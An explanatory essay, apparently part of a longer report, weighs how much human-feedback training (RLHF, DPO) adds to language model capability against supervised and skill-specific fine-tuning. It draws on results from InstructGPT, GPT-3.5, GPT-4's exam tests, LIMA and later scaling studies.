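# How Much Human Feedback Adds to a Language Model's Capability, Compared with Task-Specific Fine-Tuning

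## The claim and the terms it uses

In pretraining, developers train a large language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is the base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but answers questions badly. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on the later stages of training, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida and then produces a list of dated events, much as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

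Post-training is all the training between those two models. Developers train the model on worked examples, judgements about which of two answers is better, and problems whose answers a program can check.

A common claim is that human feedback adds little to what a language model can do. In its strongest form, the claim is that human feedback only sets the tone and format of answers and teaches the model which requests to refuse. Skills such as solving an equation or repairing a program come from pretraining and from further training on examples of those skills. If this is right, a model trained without human feedback would be blunter, untidier and less careful with dangerous requests, but it would do about as well in a mathematics exam.

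### Who has made the claim

The claim as a whole has no single identifiable author. Various people have stated parts of it, mostly in milder words.

Yann LeCun made a related claim at a machine learning conference in 2016, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* recounts. He compared learning to predict raw data to a cake, supervised learning to the icing, and reinforcement learning to the cherry. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human demonstrations and rankings. OpenAI suggested that this further training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. This supports giving the credit to pretraining, but it gives no reason to put demonstrations above rankings, because it covers both together.

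The 2023 paper *LIMA*, which the RLHF Book quotes, likewise placed a model's knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining. Lambert's own summary is that preference training is largely about style and brings a "smaller bump in capabilities" along the way. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, goes further in a footnote: training on human feedback does not really create capabilities, and conventional wisdom has it making models nicer and somewhat dumber. (The main argument of that post concerns a different rival, reinforcement learning on checkable problems.)

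The other half of the claim, that skills come from fine-tuning on examples, has less consistent support. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published post-training recipe, comes close to this view. It credits a strong and varied stage of worked examples with drawing out much of the model's capability, and puts human-feedback training last, to shape open-ended answers that no program can check. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) makes a weaker claim, that examples raise the model's capacity and human feedback then improves it further. But *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, assigns only "form" to worked examples, "taste" to preference training and "judgment" to training against a checking program. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of models that act as agents, found that examples mainly established the task interface and valid output format, while the main capability gains came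 from reinforcement learning. That training used tasks such as multi-step search, so the result shifts credit from examples to practice on tasks and is little evidence for or against the value of human ratings.

Lambert also argues against the dismissive version. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* defends the view that post-training mostly brings out existing ability, but rejects the idea that human feedback and post-training are "just for vibes". Its example is a base model that scores higher on a whole range of reasoning tests after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all post-training is cosmetic, but it doesn't defend human feedback, because a program can supply the reward in such training. An appendix to the textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replies more directly that feedback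 training, done well, does raise scores on popular evaluations, and that Llama 3's chat models did extremely well on Arena. But Arena is a site where users vote between anonymous answers, so a high score there shows that people like the answers, which the claim already allows for.

### One prompt through post-training

An invented example is the prompt "A ticket costs 12 euros and children pay half. What do two adults and three children pay?" A base model might give the right answer, 42 euros, or it might continue with another exercise, since exercises usually appear one after another.

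Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model an example answer to reproduce: two adults pay 24, three children pay 18, together 42. The probability that a model assigns to a whole answer is a product with one factor for each token, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, set out:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

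Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_1$ is its first token and $y_T$ its last, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The SFT loss, which training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right]$$

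Here $D_{\text{demo}}$ is the collection of demonstrations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs drawn from it. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and the answer tokens before it are $y_{<t}$. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01, so the least probable tokens add the most. Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum. Task-specific fine-tuning uses the same formula with a $D_{\text{demo}}$ that covers one skill, such as school mathematics.

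For preference training, developers have the SFT model answer the prompt twice. Suppose both answers reach 42, one in two clear lines and the other in a rambling paragraph, and a judge marks the first as better. The prompt, the two answers and the verdict make up one item of preference data, which counts as human feedback only if the judge was a person. According to Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, when the model should turn down a request, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one complies.

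In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these verdicts to train a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model altered to read a prompt and an answer and output a single number. Training on many thousands of pairs pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one, until the reward model can score answers that nobody has judged. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers keep the language model close to its starting point during this step because the reward model only approximates human opinion, and the language model can drift towards answers that score well but read badly.

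Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without a reinforcement learning loop, as Lambert describes it. The method dates from a paper by Rafailov and colleagues of May 2023, a time when, according to Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of the course that accompanies the book, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_w-\beta\Delta_l)\right]$$

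$D$ is the preference data, $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the winner), and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. $\Delta_w$ is the winner's log-probability under $\pi_\theta$ minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the loser. $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective ties the model to the reference.

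At the start of training the two models are identical, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are both zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the winner by 1 and lowers that of the loser by 1, with $\beta=0.1$, the value in the brackets becomes 0.2 and the loss falls to about 0.60. The loss depends on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model. Nothing in the formula depends on who chose $y_w$, so the choice could come from a person, a language model or an answer key.

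Lambert prints the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's replies, before and after DPO, to a question about what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. After SFT alone, the model wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. After DPO, it wrote a longer reply with a numbered list, bold labels and sections on applications and challenges. Lambert judges the information similar in both. One prompt is weak evidence, but this is the kind of change we would expect if the claim were true.

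Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program. In the ticket problem, the model makes many attempts, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final number is 42 and 0 otherwise, whether the solution is curt or friendly. Training raises the probability of the successful attempts.

### Three meanings of "share"

The share of a training stage can mean its share of the inputs, such as data, computing time or money. By that measure, post-training has grown from a minor stage to the largest. OpenAI's figure for InstructGPT was 2%. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The estimate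 doesn't separate human feedback from the rest of post-training.

The resources that go into a training stage are a poor guide to its effect. Byrnes guesses that if RLVR took half of all training compute, it might still account for only 0.01% of the information that training puts into the model. A commenter on the post objected that some bits matter more than others, since general reasoning ability may take as few bits as knowing which pastry a certain bakery is known for.

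Share can also mean points gained on a test from one stage to the next, or else the points that would be missing if developers had left the stage out. These two come apart easily. Here is a toy pipeline with invented scores out of 100:

| Training path | Test score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 20 |
| SFT | 60 |
| SFT, then preference training | 64 |
| Preference training straight from the base model | 45 |

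Post-training as a whole adds 44 points. SFT adds 40 of them, and preference training then adds 4, or about 9% of the total. Leaving out preference training also lowers the gain by 4 points, because it comes last. Leaving out SFT lowers it by 19, less than half of what SFT appeared to add, because preference training alone adds 25 points and produces much of the same improvement. A report that publishes only the first three rows would support only the claim that preference training adds 4 points after this SFT stage.

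Real pipelines have this problem too. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) notes that one training sequence cannot separate a stage's effect from what the model inherited from earlier stages, so it compares five paths, including two that swap the order of DPO and reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites work in which checkpoints with higher SFT scores became weaker models after identical reinforcement learning.

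Researchers also cannot remove a training stage from a finished model to see what remains; they have to train the model again without it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists the belief that RLHF is a removable filter over a neutral core among common errors, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that carry knowledge and skill.

Users might prefer the 64-point model to the 60-point one in seven comparisons out of ten. The test counts right answers, while users also notice whether an answer is clear and addresses what they asked. In a far starker case from 2022, OpenAI's labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, while OpenAI claimed only that capabilities had held up on academic tests. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Lambert quotes a note in which Alibaba's Qwen team reported that DPO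 improved its models in human preference evaluation but made them worse on benchmarks.

### The best attempt and the only attempt

A test score also depends on how many tries the model gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a single problem on which each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

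With a 5% chance of success per attempt, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so the model has about a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once. If training raises $p$ from 5% to 60%, pass@1 rises by 55 points and pass@100 by less than one. The training makes the model far better for someone who asks once, but adds almost nothing for someone who can make 100 attempts and recognise the right one.

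The formula applies to each problem separately, not to the average across a test. A model that averages 5% on a test may have a 10% chance of solving each problem in one half and no chance on the rest. Its pass@100 would then be about 50%.

Treating the best of many attempts as what a model *can* do, and a single attempt as what it *does*, works reasonably well for short problems but less well for long ones. Under this definition, training adds new ability only when the best of many attempts improves. An example from Byrnes shows the difficulty. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each right 10% of the time. Its chance of finishing is one in $10^{20}$, so no feasible number of attempts will produce a success. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model finishes about 36% of the time. Byrnes would not call that a new route to a solution,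 since every step was already within the model's reach, but the ability is new for anyone who wants the task done.

### Where the two sides overlap

The claim contrasts human feedback with fine-tuning on specific skills, but human feedback is a kind of training signal, while fine-tuning on specific skills is defined partly by its subject. Preference data and SFT examples can both be used to teach either specific skills or manners. If a judge compares two answers to the ticket problem, one ending in 42 and the other in 45, the verdict is preference data about arithmetic. SFT on a thousand polite refusals teaches manners. A developer who trains on preference pairs about code and then sees coding scores rise has found an effect of preference training on a specific skill, which the claim's usual wording doesn't cover.

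Who produced the data matters as much. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls any comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning ill-defined unless it specifies where the demonstrations came from, because SFT can pass on whatever they contain. For InstructGPT, people wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers, so both stages carried human judgement. If the demonstrations come instead from an older model trained with RLHF, some of the effect of human feedback enters the new model through SFT, and anyone measuring the stages separately will attribute that effect to SFT.

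## InstructGPT and GPT-4: what human ratings changed

The idea that human ratings add little ability is based mostly on a few models that OpenAI built between 2020 and 2023, when paid workers still ranked answers by hand, though the earliest of these models does not fit the idea well.

In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI published *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a study of one narrow skill, summarising Reddit posts. They trained some models only to reproduce the summaries that posters had written of their own posts, and trained others by RLHF on people's choices between pairs of summaries. Readers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model over the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate, 43% of the time.

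Training a model to imitate Reddit summaries is a clear case of task-specific fine-tuning, but people preferred the summaries of a model trained on human preferences. This is probably because many posters summarise badly. A model that copies them perfectly is only about as good as they are, whereas a reader comparing two summaries can choose one that is better than anything the poster wrote. However, the preference-trained model was evaluated by the same kind of human judgement it was trained on. This is a minor concern for summaries, because a summary that readers reliably prefer is more or less a good one, but it would be a serious concern for arithmetic, where readers may prefer a wrong answer.

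### Forty labelers and three datasets

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues created InstructGPT by extending the method from summaries to the full range of requests that OpenAI's customers typed into a trial page. OpenAI hired about 40 labelers, after a screening test, through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

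| Stage | Prompts | What people supplied | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of GPT-3 | none (internet text) | nothing specific to the task | 3,640 |
| SFT | about 13,000 | a written answer to each prompt | 4.9 |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | a ranking of 4 to 9 answers to each prompt | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | no labels | 60 |

A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation a machine does in one day at a million billion calculations per second. Supervised fine-tuning used about 0.13% as much compute as pretraining, and reinforcement learning used about 1.6%.

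A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt in the ranking set gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The reward model learned from all of them at once, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the other symbols are defined as in the DPO loss. If the better answer scores one point higher, the model in effect predicts that a labeler will choose it 73% of the time, since $\sigma(1)=0.73$.

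The human ratings were noisy, with two labelers agreeing on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on some groups of labelers and tested them on the group they had left out. The models correctly predicted the left-out labelers' choices about 70% of the time, compared with 72% for labelers whose ratings they were trained on.

### Who won the comparisons

OpenAI again tested the models mainly by having people compare their outputs, using prompts from customers whose data had not gone into training. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. InstructGPT still won 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions, and it won 73% against the SFT model. The paper plots GPT-3's win rate against the SFT model without stating the number, but the chart clearly shows this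 order, from worst to best: GPT-3, GPT-3 with the better prompt, SFT, and InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF. A second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, ranked the models in much the same way.

The closest comparison to task-specific fine-tuning in this study comes from two GPT-3 models that OpenAI fine-tuned, one on FLAN and one on T0. These public collections turn many standard language tasks, such as classification and question answering, into written instructions with answers. Each model was trained on about a million examples, roughly 80 times the number in the SFT set. Both still lost to the SFT model, with win rates of 30% for FLAN and 27% for T0. InstructGPT beat FLAN in 78% of comparisons and T0 in 79%.

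The two models trained on task collections clearly lost, but the comparison favored the human data. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues left both models out of their table of benchmark scores, where training on standard tasks would have been most likely to help.

Win rates don't add up as test scores do, so they don't give a simple way to divide the improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT between SFT and RLHF. Suppose they behaved like chess ratings, so that odds multiply along a chain of opponents. InstructGPT's odds against the SFT model were about 2.8 to 1, and the SFT model's odds against the FLAN model were about 2.4 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives InstructGPT a predicted win rate of 87% against the FLAN model, but labelers actually preferred it 78% of the time.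 An error that large leaves no sound basis for assigning a percentage of the improvement to SFT or RLHF.

The 73% win over the SFT model has problems of its own as a measure of what rankings added:

- The two stages learned from different prompts. Labelers had written 89% of the SFT prompts themselves. Customers had written 80% of the prompts in the ranking set and all of the prompts in the reinforcement learning stage, and the test used customers' prompts too.
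- The SFT set was less varied than its size suggests, because OpenAI made several training items from one instruction by swapping the worked examples inside it.
- The example answers were short. Half of those written for labelers' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

The SFT model had learned mostly from short answers to prompts unlike those in the test. Training it on more full-length answers to customers' prompts might have closed part of the gap, but OpenAI did not train such a model for comparison.

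However, the comparison misses part of what human rankings contributed, because they had already improved every fine-tuned baseline a little. The SFT model's error on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the data, which is normally the point to stop training. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes because later versions scored higher with both the reward model and human raters, and they chose the final checkpoint by its reward-model score. They chose the FLAN and T0 checkpoints the same way.

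Ouyang and colleagues report that human raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Yet the small model did much worse on standard tests. It scored 55% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, while the large GPT-3 scored 78%. On French-to-English translation, it scored 26 against GPT-3's 39 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

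### Losses on benchmarks, and a partial repair

For the claim about capability, the benchmark scores of the 175-billion-parameter models matter more than the votes. Here is a selection, for prompts that contain an instruction and no worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
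| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE, whether one text follows from another | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

Plain RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores by 20 points on reading comprehension and nearly 15 on translation. Ouyang and colleagues call losing ability in exchange for behaviour that people like better an "alignment tax".

They repaired part of it by mixing ordinary pretraining into the last stage. The full objective, which training pushes up, was

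$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi_\phi}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

The first bracket rewards answers that the reward model scores highly and subtracts a penalty, with strength $\beta=0.02$, for drifting from the starting model. The last term rewards the model, $\pi_\phi$, for still predicting internet text well, and OpenAI gave it a weight of $\gamma=27.8$. The extra text roughly doubled the training time. A stronger drift penalty could not replace it. When Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 100 times its normal value on the smallest model, they still could not undo the losses.

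Human ratings account for only part of the alignment tax. On DROP, almost all of the fall came at the SFT stage, before the model had trained on any rankings. Some of this was probably due to answer format. The score counts overlapping words between the model's answer and a short reference answer, so a model that replies in a full sentence loses points even when it is correct. When the prompt included worked examples, the SFT model scored 35.9 on DROP, against GPT-3's 35.3. The RLHF model still trailed at 27.8, or 33.3 with pretraining updates. With the same kind of prompt, the updates fully restored reading comprehension, to 69.9 against GPT-3's 69.8, but left translation about three points short.

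The finished InstructGPT, in the last column of the table, scores higher than the model in the SFT column on three of the five tests and lower on two, mostly by small amounts. This is close to what the claim predicts, but OpenAI didn't start reinforcement learning from the SFT model in the table. It used a different one, trained for only two passes through the demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in, and the table omits that model's scores.

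TruthfulQA is an exception to this pattern. Its questions invite popular falsehoods, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack, and an answer counts only if it is both true and informative. With a prompt of sample questions and answers, GPT-3 scored 25%, the SFT model 27%, the plain RLHF model 75% and the finished InstructGPT 69%. SFT had raised the share of true answers from 28% to 52%, but apparently by making answers less informative. Training on rankings made them both truer and more informative. The gain depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When a cautious instruction was added to the same sample questions, InstructGPT led GPT-3 only by 32% to 24%. GPT-3 may well have had the facts already and repeated the falsehoods because they are common on the internet. Even so, a person who asks once gets a correct answer more often, mostly because of the ranking stage.

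### From code-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003

OpenAI's next family, GPT-3.5, allows a similar comparison on a stronger base model. *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested three GPT-3.5 models on the same tasks under the same settings. The base model, code-davinci-002, was trained on text and code. Further training, which the paper labels SFT, turned it into text-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 added RLHF to that.

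| Test | Base | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 69.1 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | 71.6 | 66.0 | 69.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 60.2 | 47.3 | 59.4 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 10.2 | 8.5 | 15.6 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic | 10.7 | 47.7 | 56.4 |
| HumanEval, short programs, one attempt | 24.2 | 29.3 | 57.6 |

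The finished model was somewhat worse than its base on knowledge and general reasoning. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with the older and weaker GPT-3, whose MMLU score rose from 34.3 to 46.7 after SFT with similar data. They conclude that SFT helps weak base models most and can lower the scores of strong ones by a few points.

If the column headings are taken at face value, the results are almost the reverse of the common claim. SFT lowered the school mathematics score by 13 points, and RLHF then raised it by 12. SFT raised the programming score by 5 points, and RLHF raised it by another 28.

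The headings are not that reliable. OpenAI listed text-davinci-002 under a method called FeedME, which Zheng and colleagues describe as SFT on human demonstrations and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Human ratings were therefore also used in the "SFT" step, to filter the examples. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or rankings used to train text-davinci-003. The jump on HumanEval could have come from preference data that trained a specific skill, if labelers spent much of their time ranking programs, or from additional training examples.

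The huge rise on DROP is weak evidence that the model got better at reading, because Zheng and colleagues graded the text that each model wrote. A base model that finds the answer but fails to present it in the expected form gets no credit. They chose this grading deliberately because they count following instructions as an ability, and by that definition the rise is real.

For programming problems, Zheng and colleagues also measured pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. On HumanEval, the base model solved 24.2% with one attempt and the RLHF model 57.6%; with ten attempts, the scores were 68.9% and 81.3%. With 100 attempts, the base model led with 91.5%, compared with 89.6% for the RLHF model and 89.0% for the SFT model. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, RLHF raised the single-attempt score from 67.3% to 77.0%, but the score for 80 attempts fell from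 97.5% to 96.1%. Zheng and colleagues interpret these results as later training turning problems that the base model could solve eventually into problems that the model solves on the first attempt.

The conversion is convincing, but the small loss at 100 attempts is less so. HumanEval has 164 problems, and the base model's lead at 100 attempts amounts to about three of them. The base model also already reaches 91.5%, so the test could barely register a new ability if later training had created one. Later training more than doubled the share of programs that work the first time, which is a large practical change however one defines capability.

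### GPT-4's exams

The most direct evidence for the claim comes from an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4's base model and its RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability comes mainly from pretraining and that RLHF does not significantly affect it.

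The individual exams moved a good deal more than the average:

| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12, competition mathematics | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |

Thirteen scores rose and fifteen fell, by an average of about 5.5 points in either direction. The changes show no clear pattern by subject. Within mathematics, scores rose on the AMC 12 and the GRE but fell on the SAT and in calculus. The short length of the tests is a likelier explanation than training that strengthened some subjects at the expense of others. The AMC 12 has 25 questions, so the model's gain there amounts to three more correct answers. The GRE percentages are consistent with four more correct answers on a 40-question test.

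The average is more reliable than any single row. If we treat the 28 changes as a sample of possible exams, the mean change of 0.3 points has a standard error of about 1.3, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about two points to a gain of about three. That range rules out a large average effect on tests of this kind.

The released GPT-4 did slightly worse than its base model on medical questions. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023), a team from Microsoft and OpenAI, compared the two on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. They report an advantage of 3 to 5% for the base model. On one set of US licensing-style questions with five options, the base model scored 82.3% and the released model 78.6% when the prompt included five sample questions, and 81.4% and 74.7%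 when it included none. The base model led in nearly every comparison, though a simple average over all the rows in their tables puts its lead nearer 2.5 points with sample questions and 3.7 without.

Different test methods may explain part of the difference from OpenAI's flat average. Nori and colleagues had each model answer immediately with a single-token letter. In OpenAI's exams, the model first wrote an explanation, guided by worked examples with explanations in the prompt, and then picked its letter. Post-training may have reduced accuracy more when the model answered immediately than when it explained first. However, the score on the one medical exam in OpenAI's set also fell, from 77.9% to 74.7%, which is a hint against this account.

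OpenAI also found that post-training made GPT-4's confidence a much worse guide to its accuracy. The base model was well calibrated on a subset of MMLU, meaning that answers to which it gave a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time.

TruthfulQA was again an exception. GPT-4's base model was only slightly better at it than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI reports a large improvement after RLHF, though it shows the size only on a chart. In one example, the finished model is asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks and picks "yes" instead of the proverb's answer. OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data included TruthfulQA questions, so the gain is a little less certain. But it appeared on a multiple-choice test, the format in which human feedback supposedly changes nothing, and it repeats the InstructGPT result.

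### From flat exam scores to a claim about human ratings

A flat average on multiple-choice exams supports a narrower conclusion than people usually draw, because these exams don't test most of what post-training improves. The exam prompt included solved questions in the right layout, so the base model didn't have to infer what the user wanted. It only had to pick a letter, so it couldn't lose marks for rambling, stopping early or answering a different question.

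Essays and written solutions would have been a better test of the rest, but OpenAI says it could not compare the two models fairly on those. It collected free-response answers by giving a plain instruction, which favoured a model that follows instructions. OpenAI calls this a bias in the measurement, but a user who wants an essay also has to give an instruction, so for that user the advantage is real. Results from GPT-3.5 suggest how large an effect multiple-choice tests can miss. The step that Zheng and colleagues label RLHF nearly doubled the single-attempt score on HumanEval, which requires a whole working program, but barely changed the score on MMLU, which is multiple-choice.

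"Before and after RLHF" also covers more than human rankings in GPT-4's case. OpenAI describes several other ingredients of its post-training:

- classifiers made from GPT-4 itself, which read an answer, sorted it by a rubric that people had written, and supplied an extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones;
- additional SFT data aimed at weak spots;
- training data that OpenAI gathered with the help of outside experts, for example on requests about dangerous chemicals.

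The exam comparison measures all of these together, so a net change of 0.3 points could mean that none of them mattered, or that some helped and others hurt. The second explanation is plausible because it happened in InstructGPT, where training on rankings lowered the SFT model's reading comprehension score by 14 points and pretraining updates raised it by 16.

GPT-4's post-training combined SFT with human ratings, so if the flat average shows that the ratings added nothing to its exam ability, it shows the same for SFT. The average therefore can't be evidence that either matters far more than the other. A defender of the claim could reasonably reply that this SFT was about conduct and that examples of mathematics or chemistry would have raised the scores, but GPT-4's exam results aren't evidence for that.

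OpenAI mixed training problems from GSM8K and MATH into GPT-4's pretraining data to improve its mathematical reasoning. The base model scored 92% on GSM8K's test questions, against 57% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI published no run without those problems, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement they caused. A comparison of training stages would count any gain from them as an effect of pretraining, even though they are examples of a specific skill.

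## Fine-tuning on examples of one skill

Researchers can isolate the effect of fine-tuning on examples of one skill more cleanly in models with public weights than in GPT-4. They can fine-tune copies of the same base model on different numbers of examples and compare the scores.

### LIMA's thousand examples

The best-known case for needing very few examples is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 ordinary prompts and their answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. Zhou, Liu and colleagues took 400 answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories and poems from Reddit and 50 items from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 answers themselves. They used no reward model or reinforcement learning.

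"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tests the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly everything it knows and can do in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for this later training.

For the main evaluation, crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts, 230 written by members of the team and 70 taken from Reddit. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, the RLHF model from the GPT-3.5 family. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset's 52,000 examples. This comparison isolates the effect of the fine-tuning best, because the others involve different base models.

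In a separate experiment on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of Stack Exchange training examples up to 16-fold. ChatGPT graded the model's answers for helpfulness, and the grades did not improve.

These results are good evidence about advice, recipes and letters, but they provide very little evidence about mathematics or code, because the study included no benchmark for either. The crowd workers chose the answer they preferred, and nobody checked a set of calculations against an answer key or ran programs against tests. The plateau in the 7-billion-parameter experiment was also a plateau in perceived helpfulness.

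LIMA also relied on human ratings more than its training method suggests. For the Stack Exchange examples, which made up 40% of the training set, Zhou and colleagues kept only top answers with a score of at least 10 from users' votes.

### More examples, better arithmetic

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, ran the test missing from LIMA. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one skill at a time, increasing the training set from 100 examples to up to about 10,000. The skills were school mathematics (GSM8K), programming, following instructions, and answering questions that require several lookups, such as which government post was held by the actress who played a certain film role.

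Accuracy rose along a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the percentage of correct answers, $D$ is the number of training examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and skill. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on mathematics, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. With 100 examples the formula gives

$$19.47\times 100^{1/7.66}\approx 19.47\times 1.82\approx 35.5$$

and the same calculation gives 48.0% for 1,000 examples and 62.4% for the full 7,500. (The measured score at 1,000 was 46.5%, so the fit is decent.) Every tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by about 1.35. Between 100 and 1,000 examples, each extra hundred adds 1.4 points on average. Between 1,000 and 7,500, each hundred adds 0.2. The law can't hold indefinitely, since it would put the model above 100% at around 280,000 examples.

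So a thousand examples were far too few to get all the gains available in mathematics. The programming results fit LIMA's account better, since $b$ is 23.43 for the same model and going from 100 to 10,000 examples raises the fitted score only from 33% to 40%.

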